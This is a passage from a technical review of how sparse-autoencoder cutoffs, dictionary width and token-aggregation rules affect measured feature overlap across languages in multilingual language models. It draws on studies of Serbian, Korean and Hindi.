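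The assumption that all features weaken uniformly is unlikely to hold exactly. Features for concepts might weaken while features for punctuation or the alphabet stay just as strong. In that case, the features lost to the cutoff would mostly be the ones researchers care about.

If the model's internal state shrank uniformly, the activations would still shrink by different proportions because of the offset $b_i$. Suppose that $w_i \cdot x$ is 700 and the offset is −200, which gives a score of 500. If the state shrinks by 10%, the score falls to 630 − 200 = 430, a drop of 14%. Features with large negative offsets would therefore lose a larger share of their activation than others. Some dictionaries avoid this problem. Gao and colleagues, for example, rescale every internal state to the same length before passing it to the dictionary, so only a change in direction can weaken a feature.

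There is good evidence that a feature's distance from the cutoff predicts whether it will stop firing when a text is reworded. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and tested whether features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Of the features that scored closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. In random pairs of one lost and one retained feature, the lost one was closer to the cutoff about 73% of the time at layer 8 and 75–85% of the time at six other layers. The study did not test translations, but a translation changes the wording far more than a paraphrase does, so it presumably disturbs the scores at least as much.

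### Why TopK does not solve the problem

TopK keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores, so it selects the same features even if a language's scores are all lower by the same factor. But if the weaker language also activates features of its own, these can displace shared features from the top $k$.

In a hypothetical example, four concept features have activations of 10, 8, 6 and 4 on an English token. At the matching token in another language, they are 40% weaker, at 6, 4.8, 3.6 and 2.4. The tokenizer has also split the word in that language, and two features that help reassemble it fire at 5 and 4. The table compares a fixed threshold of 3 with TopK at $k = 4$.

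| Cutoff | Jaccard index with weakening alone | Jaccard index with weakening and two word-assembly features |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Under the threshold, the weakest concept feature drops out, and the word-assembly features join the list without displacing any others. Under TopK, the word-assembly features take two of the four places, so two concept features drop out. TopK does better than the threshold when weaker activations are the only difference between the languages, and worse when other features displace concept features. That displacement seems likely to be more common in languages whose words are split into many tokens.

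TopK also activates the same number of features on every token, even where the model's internal state carries little information. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of the special token that marks the beginning of a text, where their BatchTopK dictionary activates few features. The middle piece of a split word may be a similar case. Because TopK's number per token is fixed, the number of firings in a sentence is strictly proportional to its number of tokens.

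Many TopK dictionaries can keep fewer than $k$ features because they also apply a ReLU, which removes any feature with a negative score even if it is among the $k$ largest. Gao and colleagues found that the $k$ largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$, but Huang and colleagues report that the $k$th largest is often negative as $k$ grows. In that case, a feature can stop firing either because others overtake it or because its own score falls to zero or below.

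TopK loses rare features more often than common ones. In Huang and colleagues' widest dictionary, common features, which fire at half or more of all tokens, stayed active on a paraphrase 95.6% of the time, compared with 58.5% for rare features, which they define as firing at between 0.5% and 5% of tokens. A feature that fires at half of all tokens can't stand for anything very specific, so much of a stable overlap could come from features that carry little information about the meaning of the text.

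Noise also affects the two kinds of cutoff differently. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds random noise to the scores while the dictionary trains. With a target of 256 active features, JumpReLU ended up with only 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, although it overshot the target by 30% at a milder one. TopK kept the number fixed, but the noise changed which features it selected. This is only a loose analogy for a language that the model represents poorly, because the noise was part of training. It suggests that a stable number of active features is not evidence that the same features are being selected.

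Huang and colleagues also propose fixing this by training the dictionary on pairs of texts and paraphrases, so that features active on the text stay ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the reliability of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little loss in the quality of the rebuilt state. Doing the same with translations would be an obvious next step, but a dictionary trained to give translations the same features could show more overlap between languages than the model itself has.

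### How L0 and dictionary width change the overlap

L0, the average number of active features per token, depends partly on the cutoff, since a lower threshold or a larger $k$ lets more features through. Karne's main results use dictionaries with an L0 between 10 and 20. The 22.4 active features at layer 31 can slightly exceed that range because L0 is averaged over a different body of text. Karne repeated the comparisons with denser dictionaries of the same width, which produced larger and noisier active sets, but the order of the comparisons and the pattern across layers stayed the same.

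Dictionary width had a clearer effect on the overlap values. Every overlap was lower with about 262,000 features than with 16,384, though the ordering and the shape of the curves were nearly identical. Karne attributes the drop to sparser activation in the wider dictionary.

Features become more specialised as a TopK dictionary grows, because more of them share a limited number of activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* notes that a TopK dictionary produces at most $Nk$ activations on $N$ examples, however many features it has. The average feature in a dictionary of $m$ features can therefore fire on at most a share $k/m$ of the examples. With $k = 20$, that is about one token in 820 for 16,384 features and one in 13,100 for 262,000.

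More specialised features give two texts more ways to differ. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a known problem called absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" does not fire because a narrower one such as "algebra" fires instead. Suppose an English sentence activates the algebra feature, but its Serbian translation activates it too weakly to count and activates the general maths feature instead. The overlap count then has two unshared features, whereas a smaller dictionary with only a maths feature would have one shared feature. Karne raises the similar possibility that a more general feature may fire in place of one that the Serbian text does not activate, but leaves it for future work.

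Tian and colleagues also measured directly whether wider dictionaries are less reliable. For each feature, they gave a language model texts that activate the feature, asked for ten similar ones, and checked how often the feature fired on these. Human judges rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves, so the failures are mostly due to the features rather than the generated texts. Across 29 JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,000 to 1 million features, wider dictionaries were less reliable on average. A higher L0 made dictionaries slightly more reliable.

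Huang and colleagues found nearly the reverse with TopK. They trained dictionaries at three widths and three values of $k$ and measured how often rare features survived a paraphrase. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the rate from 64.5% to 49.7%. Increasing the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 barely changed it (from 57.5% to 57.0%).

The two results may be compatible. Huang and colleagues' widest dictionary is less than a fifth the size of the smallest one in the Gemma comparison, so width may start to matter only beyond the range they tested. The cutoffs could explain why L0 had opposite effects. With JumpReLU, a denser dictionary probably has lower thresholds, so a strong feature can weaken more before it drops out. With TopK, a larger $k$ puts the cutoff among features with almost equal scores. The last feature included and the first one excluded had nearly the same score in 10%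 of examples at $k = 32$ and in 54% at $k = 128$. If this explanation is right, raising L0 could make a lower-resource language's features look more shared in a JumpReLU dictionary and less shared in a TopK one.

### Comparing models with different dictionaries

Researchers usually use published dictionaries instead of training a new one for every model, and these dictionaries differ in cutoff, width and training text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) counted any nonzero activation as active in all their models, but what made an activation nonzero depended on the dictionary. For Llama 3.2 1B, whose dictionary was trained on multilingual text, a feature's score had to be among the 32 largest at a token. For two Gemma 2 models, whose dictionaries were trained mainly on English, it had to exceed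 a learned threshold.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tried to make such dictionaries more comparable. Their method was built for TopK, so with Gemma's JumpReLU dictionaries they kept only the 200 strongest features at each token. They report that the broad trends were highly consistent across both kinds of dictionary. The limit removes features at tokens where more than 200 pass their thresholds, but it can't add any where fewer do, so it doesn't make the number of active features equal in the two models.

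The name of a dictionary's training method can also mislead readers about how its features fire. Karne's dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B were trained with TopK at $k = 50$ but then converted to JumpReLU with a threshold for each layer, so they respond to weak activations like any other dictionary with a threshold. They also have twice as many features as the Gemma dictionaries, which probably explains part of the lower overlap between the two Serbian scripts on Llama (0.48, against 0.73 on Gemma). The models also have different tokenizers, so the lower overlap doesn't show that Llama is worse at recognising the same sentence in another alphabet.

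Rankings are more stable than values across different setups. In Karne's experiments, the order of the comparisons stayed the same when L0, width and model family changed. *Language Defaults Before Content* also uses JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama, but its main claim, about the order in which language and content emerge across layers, rests on swapping internal states between runs, which doesn't require a dictionary.

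Claiming that one model shares more features than another requires dictionaries that match in width, L0, training text and type of cutoff. Matching L0 is easy with TopK, because the researcher chooses $k$. With JumpReLU, it requires a search over training settings that Bussmann and colleagues describe as resource-intensive, and the match is only approximate. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* handles this by comparing only JumpReLU dictionaries whose L0 after training was between 240 and 320. Even if L0 matches perfectly on the training text, it may still differ on Serbian text, so researchers should report the number of active features separately for each language.

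## Weak firing in lower-resource languages: evidence and causes

If features fire more weakly in one language than in another, a fixed cutoff will count fewer of them as shared. One study compares how strongly features fire on average in ten languages, and another counts how often features that work in English and Russian don't fire in Serbian. Both find a disadvantage for languages with less training text, but neither separates features that fire weakly from those that don't fire at all.

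### Average activations in ten languages

In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They compared a high-resource group (English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian) with a group they call medium-to-low-resource (Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam).

Their phrases came from Neuronpedia, a public directory that lists the texts on which each feature fires most strongly. The team kept English phrases that reached at least 80% of the feature's highest activation. They cut each phrase to seven tokens (the token with the peak activation and three on either side) and used machine translation to produce versions in the other nine languages. This gave them about six million phrases. For each feature, they averaged the activation over its phrases in each language,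 and they defined the gap between the two groups at each layer as

$$\Delta A = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{med-low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}} \times 100$$

The gap was 18.06% at layer 0, peaked at 26.27% at layer 6, and was 19.89% at layer 25, the last one.

The paper also gives each language's average activation as a ratio to English, across all layers.

| Language | Group | Mean ratio to English | Standard deviation |
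|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | High | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Italian | High | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Indonesian | Medium-to-low | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Catalan | Medium-to-low | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Chinese | High | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Russian | High | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Hindi | Medium-to-low | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Malayalam | Medium-to-low | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Marathi | Medium-to-low | 0.05 | 0.17 |

These ratios suggest that the headline percentages understate the difference. The ratios average 0.44 for the four high-resource languages other than English and 0.21 for the five medium-to-low-resource languages. By the formula above, that is a gap of about 52%. But subtracting one average from the other gives 0.23, which is very close to 22.6%, the average of the 26 published gaps, so the published figures are probably percentage points of the English level. If so, "26% lower" at layer 6 means lower by about a quarter of the English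 activation, and the features fire in medium-to-low-resource languages at roughly half their average level in the non-English high-resource languages.

The amount of training text also doesn't fully explain the order of the languages. Russian and Chinese both rank below Catalan and Indonesian, even though Russian is the second most common language on the web. The top four languages all use the Latin alphabet. Script, or similarity to English more generally, seems to matter at least as much as the amount of text.

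### Problems with the comparison

Every phrase in the study activated a feature close to its maximum in English, so almost any change to the phrase would lower the activation. Even an English paraphrase would probably score below 1.0. This makes the ratios to English hard to interpret, although comparisons among the other nine languages are fairer because none of them had that advantage. A useful control would start from phrases that strongly activate a feature in Hindi and translate them into English.

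The study also didn't separate features for concepts from features for particular English words. A feature that responds to the word *the* wouldn't be expected to fire on a Hindi translation, so its inactivity there isn't evidence of how well the model represents Hindi. Such features might still fire on some Spanish or Catalan phrases, where spellings and word pieces can resemble English ones.

Seven tokens cut from the middle of a sentence are also hard to translate, because they often don't form a complete thought and the translation system has to guess the context. Translation may move the word that activated the feature to the start of the phrase, before the model has processed the words that gave it its meaning. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may bias the results, particularly for their medium-to-low-resource languages.

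The averages also don't distinguish weaker firing on every phrase from a failure to fire on some of them. Suppose a feature has an activation of 100 on each of ten English phrases. Its average on the ten translations is 75 if it fires at 75 on all of them, but also if it fires at 100 on seven, at 50 on one and not at all on two. A slightly lower cutoff might restore every missing match in the first case and none in the second.

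The standard deviations suggest whether features more often fail to fire or fire weakly. If each feature either did not fire in a language or fired at one fixed fraction of its English level, the figures in the table would imply that 74% of features fire in Spanish, at 0.77 of their English level, and that only 8% fire in Marathi, at 0.63. On this simplified model, the two languages differ much more in how many features fire than in how strongly they do. Real features vary more than the model allows, which would mean that more features fire, and more weakly, than these figures suggest. Still, a JumpReLU feature cannot fire below its threshold, so Marathi's average of 5% of the English level probably includes many zero activations. Publishing the share of zero activations in each language would settle the question.

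By the earlier calculation from Karne's margins, a weakening of this size would remove more than 12% but less than half of active features, perhaps between a quarter and a third. This is only a loose bound because the margins come from a different model, Gemma-3-27B, with much sparser dictionaries (an L0 of 10–20, compared with 59–141 for the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries). The calculation also counts some losses twice, since the averages already include the features that fell below their thresholds.

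### Features that miss Serbian

Karne's test avoids several of these problems by using full sentences and professional translations, and by directly counting how often features fail to fire. Karne first selected features that fired on both an English sentence and the Russian version of its paraphrase, which suggests that they respond to meaning. Karne then used a language model to remove features whose Neuronpedia labels described a script, a language or particular tokens.

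For each remaining feature-sentence pair, Karne checked whether the feature also fired on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of pairs for which it did not. Labels were available for four of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate divided by Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
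| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed about one English paraphrase in 14 but more than one Serbian Cyrillic sentence in three. At every layer, the smaller a language's share of web text, the more often features missed its sentences, and Serbian Cyrillic had the highest miss rate.

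The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, though, because Karne chose features that had already fired on one English version and one Russian version of each sentence. This favored English and Russian, since some features will have passed the selection only because they fired slightly above their thresholds on those particular texts. If Karne had selected features that fired in both Serbian scripts, the selection would have favored Serbian, and English would probably have shown more misses. Karne therefore describes the cross-language figures as upper bounds.

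These figures are upper bounds on Serbian's disadvantage relative to English and Russian only for features of this kind. A random sample of English features could easily miss Serbian more often, because requiring a feature to fire in Russian removes features that work only in English and favours those likely to fire in Serbian, which is related to Russian.

The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is the most reliable part of the test, because Karne used neither script for selection and the sentences contain the same words in both. At layer 16 the ratio is 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.12), which is indistinguishable from 1. By layer 53 it is 1.35 (1.23 to 1.48). The Cyrillic disadvantage appears in every topic Karne examined, and labels from a second language model give almost the same ratios.

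Some of the apparent growth in the miss rate with depth may occur because the features selected at layer 16 fire more indiscriminately than those at layer 53. The layer 16 features fired on about 23% of unrelated Serbian sentences, compared with about 4–5% for the layer 53 features. Features that fire on many unrelated sentences will also fire on many translations by chance, which lowers their miss rate.

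A simple correction divides each miss rate by the rate for unrelated sentences in the same written form. The corrected rate for Serbian Latin is 27% at both layer 16 and layer 53, while the rate for Serbian Cyrillic rises from 27% to 36%. English still improves with depth, from 19% to 8%. The confidence intervals at layer 16 are wide, so the exact values matter less than the pattern, in which the growing disadvantage appears to be specific to Cyrillic rather than common to all Serbian text.

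Karne found the same ordering in two smaller versions of the model. With the same labelling system for all three, the average Serbian miss rate at the deepest layer tested was 53.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 32.6% for the 12-billion and 26.3% for the 27-billion. The English rate stayed between 6% and 10%. The dictionaries differ between models, but this is some evidence that larger models have a smaller gap.

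### What a miss can mean

A missed feature looks the same in the data whether its score was just below the threshold or far below it. A miss has at least three possible explanations, which affect an overlap count differently.

| Explanation | What should happen to the missed feature when the cutoff is lowered | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| The feature responds, but below its cutoff | It reappears on the translation much more often than on unrelated text | Its score falls just short of the threshold |
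| A more general feature fires instead | It may stay silent, even at a much lower cutoff | A related feature fires on the translation |
| The model does not represent the concept in that language | It reappears no more often than on unrelated text | The model also fails at tasks that require the concept |

The comparison with unrelated text is essential because lowering a cutoff also adds false positives. Suppose a lower cutoff recovers 40% of the missed features on Serbian translations. This would be good evidence for weak firing if those features passed the same cutoff on 5% of unrelated Serbian sentences, but poor evidence if they passed it on 35%.

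The explanations can also overlap, as in the earlier example of a general maths feature that fires in Serbian because the algebra feature is too weak to count. Lowering the cutoff might recover the algebra feature, but the maths feature would still count as unshared. A researcher could look for such replacements by checking whether features that fire only in Serbian are similar in direction to the English features missed in Serbian.

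Karne did not test for replacement or recount the misses with a lower cutoff, and used the denser dictionaries only for the overlap comparisons. Repeating the miss-rate test with those dictionaries would be a simple next step, but their features differ from those in the original dictionaries, so checking the original dictionaries for scores below the threshold would be cleaner.

A miss does not always mean that the concept was lost. Karne inspected 60 misses and judged that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In one clear case, a feature labelled "airport" did not fire on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about Timbuktu having an airport. But a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, and not on the Serbian one. That feature presumably responds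 to something broader than its label, so it would be wrong to call this miss a failure to recognise emergency preparedness in Serbian.

More direct evidence for weak firing comes from Korean. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, looked for features linked to successful mathematical reasoning in Gemma-2-9B. They took problems that the model solved in English but not in Korean, and recorded only the strongest feature at each token of the model's written reasoning. Their candidates were features recorded in English but never in Korean.

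They then examined 28 of these candidates without the strongest-feature rule, on 40 problems that the model had solved in English. Twenty-five fired in both languages, and the other three responded to the English words *of*, *the* and *to*. The rule was so strict that it had made features look absent from Korean when most were active there at a lower level. For example, a feature for requirement peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean.

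We would expect this pattern if many misses are weak responses, but there are reasons for caution. The selection rule guaranteed that the features were less prominent in Korean, so their weaker peaks are not an independent finding. A feature also counted as active if it fired anywhere in a long piece of reasoning, a much easier test to meet than Karne's requirement that it fire at the last token. Song and colleagues give no rate for unrelated Korean text.

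Similarity between whole internal states also hints that a model may represent meaning even when the corresponding features don't fire. Sin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the states for English phrases and their translations, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. In the intermediate layers, it was above 0.8 for most languages and generally above 0.7 even for Marathi and Malayalam. This shows that similar states can produce quite different feature activations. But the similarity is weak evidence that the concepts are present, because unrelated phrases may also have similar states when averaged over all their tokens.

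### Why activations might be weaker

The best evidence that scarce training text causes weak features comes from models that researchers trained themselves. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse and colleagues varied the English share of the training data from 20% to 90% and split the rest evenly among Arabic, Chinese, French and German. They gave the models short prompts, such as one asking for the opposite of "men", and traced the features that influenced the answers.

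With 90% English data, the features for men and women were missing from the traced Arabic computation, and the model gave the wrong answer. They were present with 50% English or less. Between those two mixtures, Arabic's share of the data rises from 2.5% to 12.5%, or from roughly 90 million tokens to 440 million. The team removed low-influence features from each trace, so a feature could be active in Arabic and still not appear.

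The same experiments illustrate how a feature that is present can still cause an error by firing too weakly. The traces suggest two competing processes, one that leads to "women" and one that copies "men" from the prompt. If the features for the correct answer fire too weakly, the model copies "men". English activated the relevant features most strongly in every mixture. Its advantage shrank as the data became more balanced, but remained even when each language had 20%. The amount of text therefore appears to be one of several causes.

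Tokenization is a likely second cause, because the model has had little training on rare word pieces and also has to combine them into words. Harrasse and colleagues report a correlation of −0.82 between how finely words are split and how strongly their tokens connect to the features needed for the answer, but they measured those connections before any layer had processed the tokens.

The layers at which the gaps appear give conflicting evidence on whether tokenization causes them. In Gemma-2-2B the gap is already 18% at layer 0 and peaks at layer 6, which fits a problem with the tokens themselves. In Karne's data the two Serbian scripts are level at layer 16 and diverge later. If poorly trained Cyrillic tokens were the main cause, the difference should be largest in the early layers and shrink as the model assembles the words. An earlier gap might have closed by layer 16, which is about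 a quarter of the way through Gemma-3-27B, but that would not explain why a new one opened.

Karne speculates that deeper layers become more specialised for particular languages and scripts as the model prepares its output, and that this favours the forms most common in its training data. That would explain why English improves with depth while Serbian Cyrillic gets worse. Testing the idea would require models trained on different amounts of Cyrillic.

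The dictionary may also make a language's features look weak. A dictionary trained mainly on English, such as those for Gemma 2, learns directions that fit the model's states on English text. If the model represented a concept just as strongly in Hindi, but in a direction 30 degrees from the English one, the English feature would respond about 13% more weakly to the Hindi text (ignoring the offset).

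Harrasse and colleagues used balanced dictionaries, so an English-heavy dictionary is less likely to explain their results. They still found what they call dim features in the late layers, meaning features too weak to produce the right answer. This is good evidence that an English-heavy dictionary is not the only cause of weak firing, but it doesn't show how much such a dictionary contributes to the gaps in the Gemma models, which are much larger than the models in this experiment.

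The team then trained copies of one model further on Arabic, German or Chinese and updated the dictionary to match each copy. The largest changes were in the late layers, and the features that changed most had longer direction vectors (larger norms) afterwards. Harrasse and colleagues interpret this as stronger and more confident activation. That is plausible, but a feature contributes its activation multiplied by its direction to the model, so a longer direction could go with a smaller activation. They defined the most changed features as those whose old and new directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. It is debatable whether a change that large strengthens a feature or replaces it with another.

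Translation errors could account for part of the gap in Gemma-2-2B, given the machine-translated fragments, but they can't explain much of Karne's result. Miss rates were about the same for the professional Serbian translations as for the checked paraphrases (34.6% against 33.6% for Cyrillic at layer 53). On Cyrillic paraphrases, they were slightly higher for sentences that native speakers had corrected (27.2%) than for those they had accepted (23.9%), so awkward sentences may contribute a little. Because the Latin and Cyrillic versions come from the same translation, translation quality can't cause the difference between them.

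Scarce training text is the best-supported cause, since changing the training mixture changed the features. Tokenization probably adds to the problem in early layers. It is still unclear how much the dictionary contributes. The simplest test would be to train an English-only dictionary and a balanced one on the same model and compare their miss rates.

### Does strengthening the features help?

If weak activations hold a model back in some languages, making them stronger should improve its answers. Sin and colleagues tried this with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed. Their training objective at layer $l$ was

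$$|u_l - v_l| + \alpha\,\lVert u_l - u_{\text{orig},l} \rVert^2$$

where $u_l$ is the English activation, $v_l$ is the activation in the other language and $u_{\text{orig},l}$ is the original English activation. The first term pulls the two languages together, while the second discourages the model from doing so by weakening English.

Activations at layer 20 rose in all nine languages, by between 43% (Italian) and 94% (Marathi), while English kept 90–93% of its original level. The gains in accuracy were much less clear. The paper's abstract describes "modest but consistent" improvements, but the detailed results for Malayalam, whose activations rose by 88%, are mixed.

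| Benchmark | Before | After | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 26.34% | 27.77% | 2,497 |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 29.05% | 25.10% | 12,414 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 29.44% | 27.03% | 6,019 |

Questions on all three tests generally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored barely above that before the training and was still near it afterwards. With about 2,500 questions, the gain on ARC-Challenge could easily be chance, but the fall on MMLU is probably too large to be. Raising activations towards the English level wasn't enough to make the model better at Malayalam.

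This weakens the case that weak activation is the main problem, but doesn't rule it out. Across the nine languages, the gap in activation from English has a strong negative correlation with accuracy (−0.95 on ARC-Challenge). Scarce training text could cause both the weak activations and the poor answers, in which case strengthening the activations would do little to improve the answers. The training may also have raised activations in ways that met its objective without restoring the information they usually carry.

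Harrasse and colleagues strengthened particular groups of features instead. When they added the missing men-and-women features to the Arabic computation, or amplified the sports features on a prompt that listed several sports, the model gave the right answer. This suggests that its later layers could use those features once they were strong enough. But the researchers chose the groups by hand, searched over a wide range of strengths, and in some cases also suppressed the features behind the wrong answer. The examples show that these interventions can correct the model's answers to particular prompts, but they don't measure how many errors come from weak features.

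Song and colleagues ran the broadest test. They calculated how much more active each selected feature was in the high-resource language than in the target language, averaged over correctly solved problems. They weighted each feature's direction by this difference, combined the directions into one fixed vector, and added that vector to the model's internal state as the model generated each token. They tested two models on mathematics and psychology questions in Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Swahili, using features from English or Spanish.

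Accuracy rose by 0.25 to 5.6 percentage points in all 40 combinations of model, test, source and target language. These gains closed 1% to 69% of the gap to the source language. The higher percentages partly reflect small gaps. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.9 points in Vietnamese, which closed 69% of a 4.2-point gap.

The controls, which used Gemma-2-9B on a set of 311 mathematics problems, are less consistent.

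| Change to the model | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Add the selected features | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Add random features | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |

In Korean, the selected features helped and random ones did harm, but in Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the selected ones. There were so few problems that the Korean gain amounts to only ten more correct answers. The team also chose the features using results from the same benchmarks, which may have made the gains look larger than they would be on new problems.

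Suppressing the features chosen for Korean gave a clearer result in English. Accuracy fell from 56.9% to 50.2%, compared with 55.1% when random features were suppressed. The chosen features therefore seem to contribute to the model's reasoning in English.

Even a large and consistent gain would not show that a feature had been firing just below its cutoff. The added directions are the same at every token, so they could produce a gain whether the feature fires weakly in a language or not at all.

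## From tokens to prompts: how the aggregation rule changes the active set

A weakly firing feature can still count as active if the aggregation rule covers enough tokens. The choice of rule matters most for languages that need many tokens, because the rules' results differ more as a text gets longer.

### The main aggregation rules

In the table, $f_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$, $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ is a cutoff the researcher chooses for the combined value.

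| Rule | A feature is active if | What extra tokens do |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $f_i(n) > 0$ | Nothing directly |
| Each token separately | $f_i(t) > 0$, with a separate verdict for each $t$ | Lower the firing rate of a feature that fires once |
| Anywhere | $f_i(t) > 0$ for at least one $t$ | Give every feature more chances |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t f_i(t) > c$ | Dilute a feature that fires once |
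| Maximum | $\max_t f_i(t) > c$ | Give every feature more chances to reach a high value |

Counting each token separately gives a text one active set per token. This works better for measuring firing rates over a corpus than for comparing a sentence with its translation, because the tokens of two languages don't line up one to one.

If the cutoff $c$ is zero, the "anywhere", mean and maximum rules all select the same features. Activations are never negative, so their mean and maximum are above zero exactly when at least one activation is. The rules can differ only if $c$ is positive.

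With a positive cutoff, averaging over tokens makes a feature less likely to be counted in languages whose text is split into more tokens. Suppose a feature fires once in a sentence, at 518, the median activation of active features at layer 31 in Karne's data. Its mean is 19.9 over 26 tokens, the approximate length of an English sentence in that study, and 11.5 over 45 tokens, the length of the Serbian Cyrillic version. A cutoff of 15 would count the feature only in English, even though it fired equally strongly in both languages.

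*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) points out that a rarely active feature hardly affects the mean unless its activation is large. The mean can also be the same for a feature that is moderately active throughout a sentence and one that spikes once.

Summing activations avoids the dilution. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps the strongest few features at each token, then sums their activations over the text. A feature that fires once at 518 has the same total in both languages. But summing inflates features that fire throughout a text when the text is split into more tokens. A feature that fires at 518 on every token reaches about 13,500 in English and 23,300 in Serbian Cyrillic.

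Taking the maximum avoids both problems. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), it strengthens signals that are active at only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers. A longer text is also more likely to contain an outlier.

### The chance of firing at least once

Extra chances can have a surprisingly large effect. If a feature fires at each token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens, the chance that it stays silent through all $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$. The chance that it fires at least once is therefore

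$$q_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$, this probability is 0.41 for 26 tokens and 0.60 for 45. The "anywhere" rule would then list about 46% more features for the Serbian Cyrillic sentence than for the English one, even though each feature is equally likely to fire at any given token in both.

The same formula gives the overlap that two unrelated texts would have by accident. A feature is in both active sets with probability $q_n q_m$, where $m$ is the number of tokens in the other text, and in at least one set with probability $q_n + q_m - q_n q_m$. If every feature in a large dictionary has the same $p$, the expected Jaccard index is approximately

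$$J \approx \frac{q_n q_m}{q_n + q_m - q_n q_m}$$

| Tokens in one text | Tokens in the other | Expected overlap at $p = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 26 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 26 | 45 | 0.32 |
| 45 | 45 | 0.43 |

None of this overlap comes from shared meaning, and it makes a language that is split into more tokens appear to share more features than it does. An English–French pair with 26 and 30 tokens would have an accidental overlap of about 0.27, compared with 0.32 for English and Serbian Cyrillic. A researcher who compared the raw figures would attribute extra sharing to Serbian that comes entirely from its token count. A separate random baseline for each language pair reveals this effect, provided that the unrelated texts have as many tokens as the translations.

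The example assumes that all features fire equally often, but real features don't. At layer 31, an average of 22.4 of the 16,384 features in Karne's dictionary were active, or about 0.14%. If every feature fired at that rate, the last tokens of two unrelated sentences would have an overlap of about 0.0007. Karne's baseline for unrelated English and Russian sentences, averaged over layers, was 0.13, so some features must fire far more often than the average, at least at the ends of sentences.

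A feature that fires at half of all tokens will almost certainly appear in both versions of a sentence, so extra tokens make little difference to it. But a feature that fires at one token in 10,000 is 73% more likely to appear in 45 tokens than in 26. Fragmentation therefore adds mostly rare features to an active set.

A feature that fires once per mention of a concept, like the airport feature in the earlier example, has a lower rate per token in a language whose text is split into more tokens. A rate of 0.02 over 26 English tokens would become about 0.012 over 45 Serbian ones, and the chance of firing at least once would be 0.41 in both. The "anywhere" rule therefore doesn't favor either language for such a feature. The extra tokens do raise the chance of firing for features that respond to word pieces or positions, and for features that fire spuriously.

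The number of active features per token can vary with the language too. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes sparse dictionaries for a model designed to cover more than 70 languages. At layer 28, an average token activates about 645 features in Irish, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati. Irish and Welsh are extreme cases, but the counts still span a 2.4-fold range without them, and Cohere Labs reports that tokenization alone doesn't explain it.

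These differences can offset differences in token count, so a longer text may activate about as many features as a shorter one. The dictionary has 16,384 features, so the average feature fires on about 0.9% of English tokens and 0.5% of Gujarati tokens. If every feature fired at its language's average rate, a 26-token English text would activate about 20% of the dictionary at least once, and a 45-token Gujarati text would activate about 22% (the 45 is the Serbian Cyrillic count, used for illustration).

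### Features that stay on for several tokens

The formula treats tokens as independent, but a feature active at one token is often still active at the next. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measures how long 1,000 features per layer stay active once they start firing. In every model tested, features stay active longer in deeper layers, and the increase is steepest over the first half of the network.

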